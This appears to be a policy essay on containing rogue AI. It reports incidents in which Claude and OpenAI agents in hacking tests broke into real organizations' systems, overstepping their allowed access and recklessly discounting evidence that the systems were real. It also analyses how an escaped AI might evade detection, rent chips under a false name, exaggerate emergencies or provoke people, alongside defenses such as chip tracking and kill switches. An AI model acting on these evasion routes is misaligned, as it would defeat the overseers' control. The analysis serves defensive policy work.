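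After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The break-ins took place in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Four of those runs affected the same organization, and the other two runs each affected a different one. The earliest break-in was in April. Two of the three organizations had not noticed, The State of AI reported.

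Anthropic's first search had missed some records, and in August it found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a simple scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that Anthropic found no other cases as serious. Anthropic had to rely on Claude to investigate Claude's own behavior because a person would need more than 700 working years to read 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each.

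The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. It was most concerned about the recklessness of Claude Mythos 5, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

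In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first search. Most runs in that search probably never reached the internet, so the lower rate mainly reflects how rarely the barrier to internet access failed and is weak evidence that the models would behave well without one.

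Anthropic paused hacking tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing systems, and it announced new safeguards in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The reviews were thorough, but Anthropic began them only after a competitor had admitted to a similar problem.

### Agents that only wanted to pass a test

In both companies' incidents, the models seem to have stayed focused on their assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An agent focused only on passing a test has no use for stolen access once the test ends. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how long a rogue AI could survive, or whether it could earn money, rent compute and recruit human helpers.

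These incidents could make rogue AI look weaker or stronger than it would be. An AI trying to survive would probably be harder to catch than agents that crashed a server with their own traffic and left 22 administrator accounts behind. It could also wait for a better moment, as the Mexican army did before its second attempt to capture Ovidio Guzmán. On the other hand, the companies had turned off safeguards that normally restrain their models and had asked the models to hack. Many of OpenAI's exercises could not be solved honestly. Few institutions would give a model so much freedom in ordinary use.

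Cotra, one of the outside investigators, gave a more worried personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people get. She could be right if later models learn to avoid the conspicuous behavior that exposed these agents. The incidents cannot show whether that will happen, but companies now have much better records of what to look for.

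### Why METR thought the risk was low

In August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

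The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A simple formula shows why the reason for a low risk matters:

risk = m × c × f

Here m is the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, c is the chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and f is the chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that m is 5 percent, c is 2 percent and f is 40 percent. The risk is their product, 0.04 percent. If models become so capable that c is 100 percent, the risk rises 50-fold to 2 percent, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. If METR is right that a small c accounts for most of the safety, more capable models will remove most of it unless m or f falls.

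Anthropic's argument has a similar structure. Its *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later, Anthropic considers a model with widespread misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and rates catastrophic harm from it as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also acknowledges that models' capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

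If a rogue AI were as intelligent as the AI defending against it, defenders could not count on the rogue AI making careless mistakes. They would still have more computers, and a company could still stop an AI running on its servers by cutting the power. In July, OpenAI had that advantage from the start but did not use it until an alert on July 19. A more capable AI might not have triggered the alert.

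The agents were already good enough at hacking to find unreported flaws and break into organizations without being noticed. They were weaker at planning, which better models may correct. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research, the work that makes the next models more capable.

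## What aligned institutions would have to do to stay ahead

If better models no longer have the weaknesses that now limit the danger they pose, aligned institutions will have to rely on their own advantages. Their largest advantage is compute, but it helps only while governments know who has the chips.

### Keeping most compute in known hands

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculates that their share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, the equivalent of 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent.

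Google's figures imply a world total of about 20 million H100s, so the rogue AI in the growth example, with 0.1 percent of the world's compute, would need about 20,000. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips into China in 2024 despite American export controls. The A100 is the weaker chip, but even 100,000 A100s would outperform 20,000 H100s.

The ownership figures also have gaps. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* omits smuggled chips, does not record where chips are, and lists the owners of a significant minority as "Other". It also counts owners rather than users, and most leading developers rent their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rogue AI that rented chips under a false name would be one of very many other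 customers.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a compute limit, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. Rival countries would check each other's compliance.

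Barnett lists 15 ways this plan could become unworkable and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. He considers four reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to unknown owners. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including steady progress in algorithms and the release of a dangerous model.

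Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, by published estimates of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips would be enough in about eight years at the slow rate, or a little over two at the fast rate. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on chips, or it would soon stop working.

Tracking large data centers would do more to stop a rogue AI from growing than to stop it from surviving. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The top open models are about one terabyte, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 H100s could hold such a model. No government could watch every group of 13 chips, but one could notice a group of 10,000, which a rogue AI would probably need to train a better successor.

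Barnett suggests two ways to keep track of chips. Governments could require new chips to prove their location in order to work. Or they could discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead.

Location checks do not cover chips already sold, but those chips' share of the world's compute would shrink quickly if recent growth continued. The total stock of compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips made after the rule took effect would provide two-thirds of all compute within a year and eight-ninths within two. The checks would still fail if someone found a way to disable them.

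Concentrating chips in the cloud needs no new technology, but it creates a few very valuable targets. An AI that secretly controlled a tenth of Google's compute would have 2.5 percent of the world's total, 25 times the share in the growth example.

The clearest warning sign would be a growing gap between the number of chips sold and the number officials can locate. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had not known of any diversion. If chips were diverted without his knowledge, even the manufacturer may not have known where they went.

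Barnett warns that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, and that governments may recognize the limit only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. Even on weak evidence, tracking chips is easier to justify than halting AI development, because it costs far less and governments would also need it for milder policies.

### Keeping a lead in time

Even if governments locate most chips, the cost of building a capable model keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper training has what they call an access effect, which lets more people build a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone, including the largest companies, build a better model for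 the same money.

Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training, a small group spends $10 million, and the cost of any given ability falls to a third each year. The small group can match the leader's present model after

t = ln(1,000 / 10) / ln 3 = 4.2 years

Once training costs have fallen a hundredfold, the leading investor can spend $1 billion to train a model that would cost $100 billion today. Smaller investors also gain existing abilities, but the largest investors still reach new ones first. They can use this lead to find and repair weaknesses in software before less capable models can exploit them.

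Pilz and colleagues describe when the lead shrinks or stops helping. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing and others catch up. Defenders would then have to rely on running more copies. In other fields, attack may be so much easier than defense that a lead is not enough. For example, a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

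The lead can also disappear at once if someone steals a model or its developer publishes it. Anyone can download the internal parameters (weights) of an open-weight model and run it, so a small group does not have to wait four years to train its own. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months in early 2026.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The US government's testing center, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released in June, similar in hacking ability to a closed model released in February. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months for a newer version, GLM-5.3. These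 groups used different tests, so the larger October figure does not mean that the gap is widening.

Six months helps defenders only if they install their fixes in that time, because a published fix can show attackers where the weakness is. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

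Open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, but $1.19 with the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek didn't get as far in each attempt.

One response is to restrict the release of open models that are good at hacking, because a developer cannot withdraw a published model or repair its safeguards. But open models also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, expects such systems to fend off millions of attacks. A critic, Papadatos, replied that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.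 A U.S. rule would also not bind Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models. The White House's voluntary safety review reportedly does not cover open models.

The alternative is to give hospitals, banks and power companies early access to the best closed models and to speed up security patching. This does not depend on Chinese cooperation, but it does require thousands of organizations to act quickly. To estimate an organization's lead, an assessor can subtract the time it takes to install patches from the time open models lag behind closed ones. If the lag is six months, a hospital that takes eight months to install patches is two months behind.

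A lead in model capability would not help the defenders at first if the rogue AI were a copy of the newest closed model. They would have to regain their lead by training a better model while denying the escaped copy enough chips to do the same.

### Putting trustworthy AI in defenders' hands

The players in the Washington scenario exercise had no such model, because their worldwide shutdown included every AI that might have been able to compete with the escaped one. The participant who described the game considered this one reason they lost, because they had acted as if they had plenty of time to rebuild AI they understood.

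Shutting everything down protects people if the defending AI systems are also misaligned, but it leaves people to face the escaped AI alone. The participant also doubted a compromise in which people use only AI that follows simple, predictable instructions, because this defense might be too slow against an opponent acting at superhuman speed. But handing the whole defense to AI could mean building ever more powerful systems indefinitely, in case a rogue one was still hiding. The participant did not settle on an answer.

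The choice depends heavily on whether an AI has already escaped. Suppose an escaped AI has a 40 percent chance of taking over if only people oppose it and a 10 percent chance if aligned AI helps them. Suppose also that misaligned defenders would certainly take over, and call the chance that they are misaligned d. Using them is the safer choice if

d + 0.1(1 − d) < 0.4

This is true whenever d is below one-third, so in an emergency people should accept help from AI they do not fully trust.

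Now suppose that no AI has escaped and the chance of an escape this year is 1 percent. Without AI defenders, the risk of a takeover is 1 percent of 40 percent, or 0.4 percent. Giving AI permanent control of the defense lowers the risk only if d is below about 0.3 percent. Under these assumptions, permanent control requires about a hundred times more confidence than emergency help does.

This is a reason for defenders to keep capable AI in reserve, limiting what it can do in ordinary times and expanding its powers in an emergency. Until its powers are expanded, it could make changes that people can easily undo, such as repairing software or disconnecting a suspicious server.

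An AI reserve could fail when people most need it. If the escaped AI and the reserve come from the same developer, the escape is evidence that the reserve is misaligned too. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk but not remove it, since developers use similar data and methods. A misaligned AI in the reserve would also have a reason to exaggerate an emergency to gain more power, so the decision to expand the reserve's powers should rest on evidence from other sources.

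Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, propose two further precautions in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. The first is to study rogue AI in realistic conditions on a computer with no outside connection, so that defenders can see how it behaves before they have to fight it. The second is to stop training AI on the methods used to detect its misconduct, a practice they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. But defenders need to train their own AI on those methods, and outside experts cannot criticize methods that officials keep secret.

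Operators can test whether their AI is still reliable by planting violations and counting how many it reports. They should especially check whether it misses more violations by models from its own family than by other models. If supervisors approve every action the AI proposes, their approval has probably become a formality.

### Legal power to act quickly

Someone also needs the authority to order a shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, after the government concluded that their safeguards could not prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argued that Washington had to improvise with a trade law never meant for AI emergencies, and that the law left officials no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world".

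In July, Rep. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The department could act after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

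A bipartisan bill would fine AI companies up to $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that defied an order for a month would owe up to $600 million.

Waiting for ten deaths would give a rogue AI time to spread, so the loss-of-control condition is more useful. But the department can act only if it knows that control has been lost, and in July OpenAI itself did not know until the attack was over.

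Three bills under discussion in December would give the government more warning. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, allow the government to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Who would test models | What it would require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | Evaluations of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
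| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release | Approval comes only at release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and liability for unintended harm | Most measures start after 18 months |

The timing of testing matters because a rule that applied only at release would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before companies used them internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, partly because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

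The Commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the act's other powers would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it this month, that would be mid-2028. If open models were still four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone could then download a model as capable as the best closed models of late 2027 or early 2028.

None of these bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the president can veto their bills. The administration has meanwhile told leading developers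 to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, as they have in El Salvador, which has been under a state of exception since 2022. Officials could also use a shutdown order to punish a company that criticized them or to help its competitor. A short time limit and quick review by a judge would reduce these dangers without delaying the first order. Officials are also less likely to hesitate to act if they can slow a model or cut it off from the internet without shutting down a service that millions of people use.

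A kill switch works only on computers that the developer controls, so it cannot stop an open model or a stolen copy. Regular drills would show whether it works even on the developer's computers. A company that needed nine days, as OpenAI did in July, would not be ready.

### Acting across borders

A rogue AI could move to a country whose government refuses to cooperate. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough against a few such countries. The number of these countries matters less than how many chips they have. He would build an agreement around the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, with each bringing in its allies.

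The main obstacle is inspection, because neither government wants its rival inside a military data center. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are large and hard to copy, while an AI model fits on a hard drive. Barnett believes a country that trained a dangerous model and then deleted it might be unable to prove that no copy remained. He therefore thinks preventing such a model is much easier than containing it.

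He suggests that the two governments start by exchanging the locations of their major data centers and information about their models' abilities. It would be a bad sign if either began to stockpile chips or declared more of its data centers off limits.

If a rogue AI had already spread worldwide, governments would have much worse options. Barnett cites a 2025 RAND study by Michael Vermeer, which explored setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disrupt electronics on the ground, and trying to shut down the global internet.

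The pulse would come from a nuclear weapon exploded far above the atmosphere. In 1962, an American test about 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away, and damaged satellites. A modern country hit by such a pulse could lose the electricity that runs its hospitals, water pumps and refrigerators. Using the weapon worldwide would require nuclear explosions over countries that had not agreed to them and might mistake them for an attack.

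The internet has no single off switch because it consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Shutting it down would stop payments, deliveries and much of the defenders' communication, while copies of the AI would keep running on computers they already controlled.

Barnett notes that even these measures might fail, since some data centers are shielded against electromagnetic pulses. The measures could also weaken defenders more than the AI. Suppose a rogue AI keeps its 0.1 percent of the world's compute in a shielded building, and pulses destroy 99 percent of everyone else's. The defenders' advantage in compute would fall from 999:1 to about 10:1, and they would have to operate without reliable electricity. An AI that wanted to weaken humanity might try to provoke people into using such weapons.

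Governments have one reversible last resort. Barnett suggests that if countries stopped trusting chip monitoring, they could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let rival countries' inspectors confirm it. They would lose the economic benefits of AI, but hospitals and power grids would keep working. But as in the Washington exercise, they would also lose their AI defenders, so this makes more sense before an AI has escaped than afterward.

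### Incapacitation without deterrence

Military planning has relied on deterrence since the early nuclear era. Generous and colleagues argue that deterrence may not work on a rogue AI, because it requires an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. An AI that could replicate itself and secure its own compute and energy might not respond to sanctions, lawsuits or even force.

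This argument is weaker for an AI that wants to survive, because it has something to lose. A government could threaten to delete every copy or offer to preserve one in return for surrender. But the AI would have to believe both the threat and the offer. Italian courts earned the trust of potential defectors by keeping promises to earlier ones over many years, and no government has such a record with AI.

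Incapacitation can work even against an opponent that does not fear punishment. Switching off a server stops the AI copies running on it, regardless of their goals. A rogue AI would need money, stolen access or human help to replace lost chips the way a cartel replaces imprisoned members.

Deterrence still works on the people a rogue AI would need. A cloud company that expects a heavy fine will check its customers more carefully, and someone who rents a building for an AI can go to prison. American laws against material support for terrorists take a similar approach. Such laws work only if investigators can show that the helper knew who they were helping, and a rogue AI would have every reason to hide its identity.

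Incapacitation works only if defenders can find the AI, whereas deterrence can restrain criminals whom the police have never identified. Any copy of the AI that defenders miss will keep running.

Defenders would also need people ready to act once they had found a rogue AI. Generous and colleagues recommend setting up dedicated teams and resources in advance, which would require legislation. The teams would need technicians who could enter a data center and disconnect the right machines, along with agreements that let them work abroad. If a rogue AI changed hosts every day, a team that needed a week to get permission would arrive too late.
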